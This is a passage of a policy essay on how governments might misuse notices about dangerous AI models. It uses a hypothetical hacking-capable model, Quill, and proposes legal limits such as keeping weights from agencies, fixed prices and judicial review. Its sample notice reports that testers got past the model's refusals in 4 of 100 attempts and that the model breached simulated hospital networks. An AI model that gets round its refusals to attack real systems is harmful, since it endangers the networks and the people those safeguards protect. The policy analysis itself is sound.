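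But the order leaves the unpublished framework to specify which uses are appropriate. In September, Axios reported that people in the industry still did not know who would review the models or have access to them.

The text has other gaps. The protective clause applies when a developer gives the government access to a covered model, but it does not mention the description the developer submits beforehand, which may be what first attracts the NSA's interest. The order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so it does not stop the Commerce Department from using what it learns to justify export controls. It creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer could get stronger protection from a signed contract, but outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has one that limits how the government uses what it learns.

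A federal criminal statute already punishes officials who disclose trade secrets without legal authority. It would protect Quill's developer if an official leaked the developer's notice to a competitor, but it does little to stop an agency from quietly using the information itself.

The order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate fixes. If Quill's tests revealed flaws in hospital software, the clearinghouse could get them fixed. But the order does not require the NSA to report the flaws it finds to the clearinghouse.

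### Suspending the limits in a crisis

The main objection to all these rules is that a government able to write them can also suspend them. *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, by Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, studied oil nationalizations from 1960 to 2002 and found them more likely when prices were high and political institutions weak. In their model, the government cannot bind itself to leave a company alone, so it sometimes seizes the company even though this is wasteful. By the same logic, a promise not to take Quill would be least reliable when Quill was most valuable.

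The US government promised that answers to the 1940 census would stay confidential, but it broke that promise during the Second World War. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let other departments obtain census data for use in the war. In August 1943 the Secret Service asked for information about people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C., and the Census Bureau supplied the names and addresses of 79 people within about a week. The disclosure was legal because the 1942 act had changed the law.

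Defenders of limits reply that suspending them is at least politically difficult and visible. The census case partly supports this. Congress had to pass the exception openly, but how the Secret Service had used it became widely known only in 2007, when the researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson published the evidence. An AI law could require agencies to log every use of a notice and publish the log after two years. Congress could suspend that requirement too, but would have to do so publicly.

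Limits can also disappear without a crisis. Congress has let the 2015 Act lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and the current extension runs out on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Business groups want a ten-year renewal, but the standoff has lasted more than a year (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Even after the Act expires, its protections still cover information that companies shared before then, and an AI law should copy that clause. Limits in an executive order are weaker still, because a president can revoke them without Congress, as Trump did with Biden's reporting duty.

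Some of these rules would fail faster than others. If Congress repealed a ban on other uses, an agency that already had Quill's weights could start hacking with them immediately. An agency that had only been notified about the model would still have to get it from the developer, which could go to court or tell the public. A rule that keeps the government from having the weights is therefore the most valuable one in a crisis, because officials still wouldn't have the model if the rule were suspended.

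### A sample notice

Under these rules, Quill's developer might send CAISI and two congressional committees this notice on 3 March:

- **Status:** Quill finished training on 20 February. About 200 employees use it, and nobody outside the company has access.
- **Hacking ability:** Quill broke into 38 of 50 simulated hospital networks without human help.
- **Safeguards:** Quill refuses requests to attack real systems. Testers got around the refusals in 4 of 100 attempts.
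- **Flaws:** The developer has reported 212 flaws to the makers of the software.
- **Release:** The developer plans to release Quill on 1 June.
- **Permitted uses:** Officials may use this notice to assess Quill's safety, warn people at risk and enforce safety law.

The notice leaves out the weights, the details of the flaws and the methods used to get around the refusals. But an intelligence agency can tell from the figure of 38 out of 50 alone that Quill is worth having.

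| Rule | What it blocks or slows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, not weights | Early access by means of a copy sent with the notice | Asking or ordering the developer to supply Quill |
| Testers separate from users | CAISI passing the notice or its test access to a hacking team | A contract that the hacking team negotiates itself |
| Ban on other uses | Orders to supply or change Quill that rely on the notice | The same orders, if officials can prove an independent source |
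| Notice to Congress | Operational integration that legislators never hear about | Any step that Congress supports, including nationalization |
| Reasons, a deadline and a judge | An unexplained or indefinite ban, and the bargaining power it gives officials | A 30-day delay, or a longer one that a judge approves |
| Price fixed in advance | Cheap compelled supply, or nationalization at a discount | Any step the government will pay for, including buying shares |

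Suppose an NSA officer hears about the notice anyway and wants Quill for spying. The officer can't get the weights from CAISI, which doesn't have them. An order under the Defense Production Act would require proof that the NSA had learned about Quill from another source, and the NSA would have to pay the fixed fee. Officials could threaten to block the release, but the threat would be much weaker after 30 days unless a judge agreed with them.

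Under all six rules, the officer could still offer to buy access from the developer, and the developer could agree, as Anthropic apparently did with Mythos. A ban on such sales would also stop agencies from using Quill to protect their own networks. A narrower rule could require the developer and the agency to report to Congress any supply agreement they make within a year of a notice, and to say whether it allows offensive use.
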